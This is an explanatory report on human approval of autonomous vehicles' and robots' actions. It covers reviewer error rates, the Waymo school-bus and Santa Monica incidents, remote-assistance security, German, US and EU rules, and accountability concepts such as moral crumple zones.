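John Deere's rule that several reviewers must agree can also work with two people. If each detects 70% of unsafe proposals and rejects 2% of safe ones, and their errors are independent, together they detect 91% of unsafe proposals and reject about 4% of safe ones. This takes twice the staff time, and the robot has to wait for the slower reviewer.

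Adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Two reviewers who each reject 2% of actions at random will together reject about 4%, and an approved action will still be as likely to be unsafe as an unchecked one.

Independent review is also hard to achieve. Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on the aircraft simulator, and adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error. The pairs were not independent reviewers, since they shared a screen and the co-pilot also had to solve arithmetic problems. Skitka also cites an earlier study in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. Reviewers should therefore answer without seeing each other's answers, and perhaps without knowing whether anyone else has the same request.

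The second reviewer could be software. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers stopped only 6 of the 116 that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the software's, they would have stopped about 16, so people and software tended to miss the same commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check would have blocked in that experiment, so its false alarm rate there is unknown. A robot also requests help when its own software has low confidence, and a second program that uses the same cameras may have no better information.

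### Required reasons and training

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Requiring reasons only for rejections makes approving even easier. But after a few hundred requests, typing "path clear" may become as automatic as tapping yes. A small task that requires looking at the picture, such as tapping the nearest pedestrian, would be harder to do by habit.

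In the earlier example of 70 agents serving 3,000 cars, the agents were busy 70% of the time when cars drove for 30 minutes between requests. If giving a reason added ten seconds to each 30-second answer, they would be busy about 93% of the time, leaving little room for a surge in requests. Companies could require reasons only for proposals where a mistake would be serious.

There is also no good evidence that reminding people of their responsibility makes them more careful. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the experimenters had not created that feeling. In a study of staff selection in Romeo and Conti's review, stressing responsibility did not make people check the AI's recommendations more thoroughly,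 but telling them about its possible errors did.

Skitka's second experiment also supports specific warnings. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify. Students who learned about the two typical errors and how to avoid them still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This training did not help students notice events that the aid failed to mention. It is inexpensive, though, and an approver could repeat it with examples from the company's own seeded tests.

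## What an approval can and cannot guarantee

Training and seeded tests can make an approver's judgment better, but an approved action is safe only if several other things also go right. Anyone who argues that "a competent person approved it, so it is safe" relies on six premises:

1. The robot asked in time.
2. The evidence was true and sufficient.
3. The person judged it rightly.
4. The scene had not changed when the robot moved.
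5. The answer came unaltered from an authorised person.
6. The robot did what the person approved.

The argument needs all six. If each one holds in 99% of cases and they fail independently, they all hold together in only 94%:

0.99⁶ = 0.941

For all six premises to hold 99% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.8% of the time. When a premise fails, the action may still turn out well because most proposals are safe, but the approval is no longer a good reason to expect it to. The approver's competence mainly affects the third premise.

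### Hazards that leave no time to ask

The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school and was empty. It turned a corner and drove north at 17 mph, past a queue of vehicles in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet before that spot.

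A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, acted only after the impact, first calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb. An earlier request could hardly have helped, because a car at 17 mph travels 2.3 metres during a network round trip of 0.3 seconds, and 38 metres while a person takes five seconds to decide. Waymo acknowledged in a letter to Senator Markey that requests "aren't designed to help the AV with real-time collision avoidance".

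A person could have made a difference earlier by deciding how slowly a car should pass a school at drop-off time, or whether it should pass at all. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. That caution has to come from a rule set in advance, because the car may have nothing specific to request approval for until a child appears.

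A robot can also fail to request approval even when it has time to wait for an answer. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Because the car had already stopped, it could have waited for a person's approval before moving again. An approver could have kept it stopped, provided the cameras showed where she was.

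Waymo writes that its cars are also designed to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. In Santa Monica, however, the car stopped in its lane, and the agent later directed it to the kerb. Waymo does not explain in its letter after which collisions a car should stay where it is. NHTSA is examining both the driving before the impact and the company's response afterwards.

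### Pictures that are true but incomplete

An approver doesn't see exactly what the robot's sensors recorded. In the framework by Shi and colleagues, software in the vehicle and at the operator's workplace may modify the data before it reaches the screen. Compression can blur a small object, and an overlay can cover one, so the picture can be misleading even when the camera worked perfectly.

An accurate picture can also leave out what the approver most needs to see. Two seconds before the Santa Monica crash, a picture of the car's lane would probably have shown a clear road, because the queue would have hidden the girl. An approver who confirmed that the lane was clear would have read the picture correctly. A still picture of a school bus may not show that its red lights are flashing, because the camera can catch them between flashes.

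A few seconds of video would solve the problem with the lights, but not the one with the hidden child. To help with the second problem, the screen could shade the areas the sensors can't see, so the approver knows that "clear" means only "clear as far as the car can see". An approver who thinks a shaded area matters could then answer "cannot tell".

### The Austin school bus

The best-documented case of a remote assistant giving a wrong answer happened in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the sequence of events.

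At about 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes each way, with a turning lane but no divider. It was light out and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

Three ordinary cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before anyone answered, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo car. An agent in Novi then replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

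The software had correctly stopped for the bus, and it would have stayed there if it had treated silence as a refusal. In this case, the answer from the human check caused the violation.

NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Neither explanation looks likely. The Waymo agents who hold only foreign licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. A delay would matter only if it showed the agent the bus as it was before its signals came on, but the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent the question.

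The more likely explanations are poor pictures, the double-barrelled question or a misreading. The passing cars may also have misled the agent by making it look as if the bus was not stopping traffic. No published evidence shows what was on the agent's screen, so any of these explanations could be right.

### The inquiries so far

The Austin case is one of many in which Waymo cars passed stopped school buses, and the others may have had different causes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a group of incidents from autumn 2025 to its driving software. The cars would stop or slow for a bus, then drive on when the software calculated that they might be in its way. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September had changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, which made the error possible. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked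 to the fault, and it installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The report does not mention remote agents.

NHTSA had nevertheless asked Waymo about remote assistance in a letter of December 3, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria by which the software or a person could let a car proceed. It also requested the time of each request for help and any video of remote assistance during the incidents. The agent in Novi gave the wrong answer less than six weeks after the letter.

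NTSB is also examining a January 14 passing of a bus on a special-needs route, and it later added another from March 25 (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*). On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, which examines whether an earlier remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

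The Austin school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six. No public evidence shows that remote agents caused the others, so the total doesn't measure how often agents give wrong answers. The query may show whether some of the later incidents also followed a person's answer.

Waymo and its critics disagree about how serious the record is. Education Week (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, who said its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and do better than human drivers. The safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they are perhaps ten times worse. School Bus Fleet notes that Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But human drivers meet far more school buses, so a fair comparison needs the number of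 violations per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo in a letter how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to calculate Waymo's rate.

Koopman expects NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them, while an NHTSA investigation can lead to a recall.

### Changes after the approver has looked

An approver cannot guarantee that a scene will stay the same, and the older the evidence they relied on, the more likely it is that the scene has changed. The robot can make a last check before it moves, but it can catch only the changes it is able to detect and interpret. Zoox says its robotaxi won't follow guidance that conflicts with reality, which can be true only when the robotaxi recognizes the conflict.

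### Who sent the answer

An approval cannot be trusted if a stranger can forge it. Authentication establishes who sent a message, which prevents a stranger from posing as the approver and telling a car that the road is clear. Secure protocols also reveal whether anyone altered the message on the way. Encryption separately protects passengers' privacy by stopping outsiders from reading messages between the robot and the approver.

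Nearly all the public detail on how companies secure remote connections to their vehicles comes from the companies themselves. May Mobility requires "mutual TLS", in which the vehicle and the computer contacting it each prove their identity with a digital certificate. Waymo also authenticates both ends of the connection. Its agents need a hardware-backed second proof of identity to log in, and their accounts can use only the tools they are certified for. Waymo says an independent audit of its remote assistance programme covered cybersecurity. Tesla requires a similar hardware-based login before anyone can connect to a vehicle, and Zoox uses a private wireless network. Motional and Nuro describe their protections only in general terms.

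Aurora keeps the details of its security design confidential, but says that neither its own staff nor an outsider can remotely steer, brake or accelerate its trucks. That rules out an attacker driving a truck remotely, but an attacker may still be able to answer questions meant for remote staff. In Austin, one incorrect "No" was enough to send a car past a school bus. Someone with access to the system that sends these answers could give the same "No" to many cars at once.

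A login identifies an account but not the person using it. Waymo limits this weakness by requiring badges to enter its control rooms. A farmer's phone lacks that protection, so anyone who picks it up unlocked might be able to send a tractor back to work unless the app requires a fresh login.

The evidence an approver sees needs the same protection as the approval itself. If an attacker replaced live video with a recording of an empty road, even an honest and careful approver would give approval. Cryptography also cannot stop someone from jamming the signal. A fleet that waits for approval would then stand still, which is safer than moving on forged approvals but could block a street.

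A secure channel also delivers a mistaken answer intact. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the "No" in Austin.

### What the robot does with the answer

At all seven companies, the driving software stays in control when it carries out a person's answer, except when Tesla resorts to remote driving. This protects against some human mistakes, but the robot may also do something the person did not approve. May Mobility's software, for example, can adjust, delay or reject a suggestion. Suppose an agent approves a path that leaves a metre between the car and a parked lorry. If the software then narrows the gap to avoid an oncoming van, the change may be sensible, but the car is following a path that nobody approved.

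One solution is to let the software make an approved action more cautious without asking again, by starting later, moving more slowly or staying put. A different path would need a new approval. The rule needs an exception for a car already in the oncoming lane, because stopping there may be more dangerous than finishing the manoeuvre.

In the fault behind Waymo's 2025 recall, cars stopped correctly, but their software then started them moving again. If a person had told such a car to stay, the result would have depended on whether the software had to obey or could treat the instruction as one input to its decision. A refusal should be binding, even in a system that treats approval as advice.

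An approval also cannot rule out ordinary mechanical failures, because an approver can consent to a plan without knowing whether the robot's wheels will slip or its gripper will miss.

### Can the robot catch a wrong answer?

The companies mainly respond to worries about human error by saying that the vehicle can reject bad advice. Some laws also require it to do so. Markey's office found that all seven companies gave this assurance, but argues that the Austin case casts doubt on it.

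Waymo writes that its software is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions", and that it tests this in every software release. A car can test a path by checking it for objects. But the agent in Austin answered a factual question about a bus, which the car's software had sent because it had not settled the answer itself. Waymo's claim about paths could be true and still offer no protection against the wrong answer in Austin.

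A simple calculation shows how much depends on this difference. Suppose 1% of proposals are unsafe, the person misses 10% of those, and the robot's own check also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe and gets through:

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001

If the robot asked because it could not judge the fact itself, its check misses every wrong answer about that fact:

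0.01 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.001

If the person and the robot miss exactly the same hazards, one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and gets through, the same as with no robot-side check. If they share only some blind spots, the rate is lower. For example, if 5% of unsafe proposals involve a hazard that neither can see, and each still misses 10% overall, the rate is about one in 1,900. The table applies these rates to 70,000 requests, about a day's worth for the 3,000-car fleet in the earlier staffing example at one request per hour of driving.

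| Relation between the misses | Unsafe proposals that get through | Number in 70,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 | 7 |
| 5% of hazards hidden from both | About 1 in 1,900 | About 37 |
| Robot cannot judge the fact | 1 in 1,000 | 70 |

The 1% and 10% are assumptions, and no company has published the figures needed to replace them. A company could measure the overlap by giving its approvers and its software the same seeded faults and counting how many both miss. Most unsafe actions that get through would not end in a crash. (The share among approved actions, calculated with the rubber-stamp formula, is almost the same.)

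A real fleet probably has a mixture of these cases, and the statement "the vehicle can reject bad advice" does not distinguish between them.

### Checks that use other information

A robot-side check is more useful if it draws on information the approver didn't have. Koopman points out that Waymo could have used online tracking software to avoid school buses. School Bus Fleet shows a dashboard warning from the company HAAS Alert that tells drivers when a school bus has stopped ahead. A car that received such a warning would have good reason to reject an approver's "No", even if its camera images were inconclusive. A missing warning would prove little, because not every bus has the equipment.

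The car's software can also take into account that wrongly waiting for a school bus loses the time children need to board, while wrongly going may mean hitting a child. A sensible rule would keep the car stopped whenever its software detects a possible active school bus, and let it go only when two approvers independently agree that the bus is not active. The car would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus, but a bus that is picking up children soon drives away, after which the car can go.

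Waymo noted in its recall report that the sensors its cars use to avoid people kept working while the cars passed school buses. No collisions occurred, and the sensors are a real safeguard, but they can't prevent every collision. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car with working sensors hit a child who came out from behind a stopped vehicle. Traffic has to stop for school buses partly because children can appear that way.

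The companies' own safety records don't show how well their checks work. Senator Markey asked the companies for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional reported none, though the senator's office said its cars typically have a human supervisor on board. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks. Zoox referred to the crash reports it files with the government, but those might not include a case like Austin, where there was no crash.

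### Guarantees that a company can keep

A company can guarantee that a robot will not take a particular action before it receives an answer. Engineers can test this by withholding answers and cutting the connection while the robot waits. The mechanism that blocks the action should be separate from the driving software, so that the software can't proceed anyway, as Waymo's cars did with school buses in 2025. Most of Waymo's requests to remote agents carry no such guarantee, because its cars usually resolve the question before the agent replies.

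This guarantee applies only when the robot detects that it needs approval, and the human's answer can still be wrong. The Austin car, for example, apparently waited for its answer and then passed the bus.

A company can also guarantee a record of who answered and what they answered. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens its remote assistance software, and links the session to that person's user ID. May Mobility adds every agent's proposal to the vehicle's log and records agents' screens throughout their shifts. In the Austin case, NTSB published the exact question, the answer and the city where the agent worked. If the screen recording also survives, investigators may be able to tell whether a wrong answer resulted from a poor picture or the agent's poor judgment.

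May Mobility permanently deletes its logs at the end of their retention periods, and it does not keep the raw data streamed to an agent after the session ends. Koopman attributes most of the Austin reports to enforcement cameras on the buses. Without such cameras, a violation might come to light only after the company has deleted its footage, or never. A company should therefore keep the evidence long enough for outsiders to report a fault.

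Finally, a company can state a measured error rate and the conditions under which it holds. For example, it might report with 95% confidence that a group of approvers, working in daylight with a particular screen, rejects at least 90% of seeded school bus faults. Waymo measures its agents' correctness as well as their speed, but its letter gives no results. The company's independent audit checked training and daily practice against an industry standard, which is useful but does not give an error rate.

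Very low error rates take a great deal of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one proposal in 10,000 is unsafe and gets through, a company would need to examine about 30,000 representative proposals and find no such case:

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

A large fleet might produce 30,000 requests in half a day, but someone would have to establish the right answer to each one, which would take 500 hours at a minute apiece. The result would apply only to the software, screens and kinds of street in the sample, so a new software release could require repeating the work.

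## Legal duties and responsibility for approvals

German law makes much of the approval cycle compulsory. Sections 1d to 1g of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, set out who may approve a driverless vehicle's manoeuvre, what the vehicle must send that person and when it must reject their answer. The current text, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments up to May 2026.

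The Act calls the approver the technical supervisor, who must be a natural person, not a company or a program. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres, but the vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring.

### The German approval cycle

In the standard case, a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a lorry has broken down ahead of it on a street with a solid centre line. The driverless car behind the lorry must enter a minimal risk condition and switch on its hazard lights. It must then be able to propose a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line, and send the supervisor enough data to decide. If something other than a traffic rule prevents the car from continuing on its own, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the car still carries out itself.

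The supervisor has a duty to assess the proposed manoeuvre and to release it, rather than leave the car standing, if the data make a judgment possible and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic safety. A supervisor whose picture is too blurred to judge the manoeuvre therefore has no duty to approve it, which gives the answer "cannot tell" a legal basis.

The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and stop instead if the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders. The implementing ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), applies the same rule to manoeuvres the vehicle proposed. This makes the robot-side check a legal duty, but the Austin case suggests that the duty doesn't help if the car can't recognise the danger.

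The Act also requires the vehicle to request a release with "sufficient" time in reserve. If the radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to it, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. Under the AFGBV, a vehicle without ordinary driving controls can leave that condition only on the supervisor's initiative, so it must stay there if the supervisor does not respond. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road immediately.

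Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must normally investigate what caused it and whether it was necessary, and the result must be recorded. This could take longer than the approval. If the approval takes 30 seconds and the investigation and record take another minute, a supervisor can handle 40 stops an hour instead of 120. Software could fill in most of the record, but the supervisor might then confirm it as automatically as a routine request.

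### What the records contain

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the vehicle's position and speed, commands sent to it from outside, and connection data such as latency and bandwidth. The vehicle records this data when a supervisor intervenes and after events such as crashes and near misses. An injured person can demand the data if they need it for a legal claim.

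The AFGBV describes the list as exhaustive, and it doesn't include the pictures on the supervisor's screen. The required data would therefore show when a supervisor released a manoeuvre, but not what the supervisor saw. The company may keep pictures in another system, subject to privacy law.

### The numbers the ordinance leaves out

Under the AFGBV, the vehicle may not normally accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared with standing passengers on board. It must keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds with traffic that has right of way. A person who steers the vehicle at walking pace with a handheld remote control must stay within 6 metres of it.

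For approvals, the ordinance sets no response time, maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, latency limit or permitted error rate. Two companies could each declare their arrangements sufficient, even if one had a supervisor for every five shuttles and the other had one for every 50.

Local authorities can partly fill this gap. To get a permit for an operating area, the keeper must show that someone can release manoeuvres there at all times. The authority must withdraw the permit if that is no longer assured. It can also attach conditions at any time, so it could set a staffing ratio for one town. This flexibility is defensible because a shuttle on a fixed route may need far less help than a taxi fleet, and research has not established a single safe ratio. But the word "sufficient" gives little guidance to a company planning its control room or to a court judging it after a crash.

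The AFGBV is much more specific about qualifications. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, plus training from the manufacturer and a licence for that class of vehicle. Anyone with more than three penalty points on their driving record is ineligible. Supervisors can also delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These assistants must train at least once a year and take a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. They may approve manoeuvres if they hold the right licence.

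An engineer may understand why a sensor failed and still overlook a cyclist beside the proposed path. The ordinance requires tests that can show the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones, but it doesn't require measuring how often a supervisor spots hazards. The assistants' practical test comes closest to measuring this, but the ordinance sets no pass mark for it.

### The United States and the missing count

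No federal standard governs remote assistance in the United States. When the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies, all of them refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help from remote staff. The senator's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy, and that regulators need the figure to judge safety. It considers Tesla's refusal especially worrying because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely.

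The companies answer the broader criticism by saying that their vehicles can perform all driving tasks safely without remote assistance. Counting every request for help would exaggerate how much Waymo's cars depend on people, because the cars often resolve the problem before an agent replies. Publishing the count could also make a cautious company look worse than a rival whose cars seldom request help when they should.

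A regulator could reduce these problems by collecting the numbers of requests sent and human answers used per 1,000 miles. It could compare these figures with traffic violations and crashes, and keep commercially sensitive details confidential. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell how much a company's safety record depends on its approvers.

The companies also differ in their driving licence requirements. Waymo is the only one of the seven with a substantial share of remote staff who hold no US licence. Its overseas agents, about half the workforce, must hold a local licence. Motional requires US licences but makes an exception for a few people who can't get one because of a physical disability.

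Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because road rules differ between countries. The concern is reasonable, since a Philippine driving test is unlikely to cover what to do when an American school bus has its stop arms out. But companies can teach those rules separately, and US licences come from individual states whose rules also differ. Motional's exception shows that some of what a licence certifies, such as the physical ability to drive, doesn't matter for answering questions on a screen. A test on local rules and recorded street scenes would better match the job.

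The senator's office adds that a vehicle with nobody on board needs stricter safeguards than one with a backup driver. That seems right for any future standard, because a backup driver may be able to correct a mistaken approval, while an empty car has only its own checks to catch one.

### California's 2026 rules

States have written their own rules in the meantime. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new ones on April 28, 2026. A hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

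California's DMV rewrote its definitions of "remote assistant" and "remote driver" to match SAE International's, according to the *Final Statement of Reasons* that explains its rules. Companies had objected that the draft requirements did not fit industry standards. A person who confirms a fact for a driverless car should therefore count as a remote assistant in California, as under SAE's standard.

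The DMV also replaced a well-known measure of how often test vehicles need a human. Companies used to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the autonomous mode was switched off. The agency decided that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary cases. Companies must now report system failures in which a test driver takes over. This measure is more focused but misses remote approvals, because the remote approver is not a test driver taking over.

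When public safety requires it, the California DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its vehicles operate (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). After a backlog like the one during San Francisco's blackout, the DMV could in principle limit the company's fleet size until it showed it could answer its cars' requests.

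Companies must also answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, as Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This is a substantial change from the blackout, when a San Francisco dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The limit does not cover how long a car waits after sending an approval request. The emergency-response provisions apply from July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker.

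Since the same date, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation. The legal publication Inside Global Tech reports that the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. If a remote agent wrongly tells a car to pass a school bus, the notice goes to the manufacturer, not the agent. The company therefore has a reason to find out whether the agent, the picture the agent saw or the software was at fault.

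### European rules for machines and AI

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 applies from January 20, 2027. It covers many robots that work away from public roads, such as construction machines and warehouse trucks. Separate vehicle rules cover cars and most farm tractors, but a small field robot that pulls weeds could fall under the Machinery Regulation.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a "supervisory function" where relevant, meaning occasional remote surveillance through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. The supervisor may use this function only to stop or start the machine, or to bring it to a safe position and state. To do so, the supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices must be working. The machine must not be able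 to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

The supervisory function covers approval in the narrow sense, so a weeding robot could stop at a dark patch, show it to a supervisor and restart once the supervisor approves. Drawing a new path around the patch appears to go beyond the orders this function allows, so the manufacturer would probably have to meet the separate requirements for remote control. The regulation also requires information that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. One still picture on a phone would rarely be enough, since it can't show what is behind the robot or whether someone is walking towards it.

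Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

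The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to fewer outdoor robots than its wording suggests. As adopted in 2024, the Act could cover AI safety components in machinery that needed an outside assessment. Road vehicles such as robotaxis, farm vehicles and civil aircraft, including drones, were on a separate list. The article does not apply directly to these, but lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for each sector.

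The article sets no maximum workload or minimum detection rate either. Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Being aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough for a robot's approver, since general warnings helped little in Skitka's experiments. An organisation would have a stronger case that its oversight was effective if it could show results from seeded tests.

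### Who pays and who had the duty

Compensating an injured person is usually simpler than deciding who is to blame. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries caused by its operation, even if the keeper is not at fault, and must have liability insurance. A claim against the technical supervisor personally would normally require proof of fault. US employers are also generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, though using contractors can complicate this.

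The German Act also divides the duties among those involved. The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, the keeper ensures that the supervision works, and the supervisor judges each proposal. The table shows how these duties apply to five failures and compares them with the records the law requires.

| What went wrong | Who had the main duty | What the required records would show |
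|---|---|---|
| The vehicle asked too late or sent a poor picture | Manufacturer | The connection quality, but not the picture |
| Nobody qualified was free to answer | Keeper | Little, since the list doesn't cover the queue |
| The supervisor released a visibly dangerous manoeuvre | Supervisor | The time of the release, but not what was visible |
| The vehicle carried out a manoeuvre it should have refused | Manufacturer | The command and the vehicle's movements, but no camera images |
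| The link failed and the vehicle kept going | Manufacturer | The connection data and the vehicle's speed |

The records are much better evidence of who pressed a button than of why. They could also make the supervisor look more responsible than the company that chose the camera view or the number of vehicles.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a failure of an automated system they had little control over, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

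One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators took this to mean the valve was shut. Early accounts blamed human error, although the panel had misled the operators. An approver can be misled in a similar way if the screen shows that an answer was sent but not whether the robot has acted on it.

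In a hypothetical case, an approver has six seconds per request, one forward camera view and five cars waiting. The first car requests approval to pull out around a parked van. The lane ahead is clear, so the approver says yes, and the car hits a cyclist coming up from behind. The log records the approver's name, the time and the word "approved", but not that the screen had no rear view or that managers expected an answer within six seconds.

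Taking longer would not have revealed the cyclist to the approver. At 20 seconds per request, the fifth car would have waited 80 seconds instead of 24, and the approver might have been reprimanded for slow work. The approver could have answered "cannot tell", if the screen offered that option and the company did not punish people for using it. A designer could have added a rear camera view, and a manager could have put more people on the shift, so blaming the approver alone would leave the next one with the same problems.

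Approvers still have some responsibility. If the screen clearly showed a cyclist and the approver tapped yes while watching a film, it would be fair to give the approver much of the blame. In the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators found that the test driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided against charging the company, while the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was inside the car and had a duty to watch the road, which gave her far more control than a remote approver has. The case shows that a worker's real mistake can draw attention away from the employer's.

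### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for judging such cases, which they call tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

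The car that hit the cyclist fails the tracking condition. Everyone involved wanted it to wait for cyclists, but its software did not respond to the one behind it, and neither did the approver, who had no rear view. With a rear view and software that reliably yielded to cyclists, the car could have met this condition without human approval.

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a designer who never sees the street may have a good deal of meaningful control over a robot, even when the person who presses the button has none. A robot that always stopped for school buses might be under better human control than one that stopped, asked a hurried approver and drove on after a wrong answer. This account is unusual because most policies treat a person's involvement as the main sign of control.

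Tracing is harder to apply to the approver. If nobody had explained that the screen left out the area behind the car, the approver did not understand the system well enough to answer for this failure. The engineer who chose the view or the manager who set the six-second target might have understood it, but each may have known only part of the problem. The engineer may have expected approvers to take 20 seconds, and the manager may have assumed that the picture showed everything important. If no one understood how the two decisions worked together, the tracing condition fails, even though the log contains a name.

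A company could address this by making one person responsible for the whole approval process, with the authority to add staff, change the approval screen or take cars off the road. Without that authority, they would only be a more senior person to blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They would also need to see the approvers' error rates and the length of the queue.

The two conditions are difficult to turn into a legal test because they set no figure for how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, and people disagree about which reasons should count. A passenger may want the car to hurry past the van, while a cyclist wants it to wait. A company could also satisfy the tracing condition too easily by naming an executive who has read the manual but has no part in daily operations. The conditions work better as questions about a particular design than as a one-time certification.

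### Armed robots

Weapons are the hardest case because the operator may be approving a decision to kill someone. US policy is in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

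The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing, which is close to an approval request. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from that review, including those that protect bases and crewed vehicles from sudden attacks by targeting equipment such as missiles. When impact is seconds away, waiting for a distant approver could lead to the deaths of the people the weapon is meant to protect.

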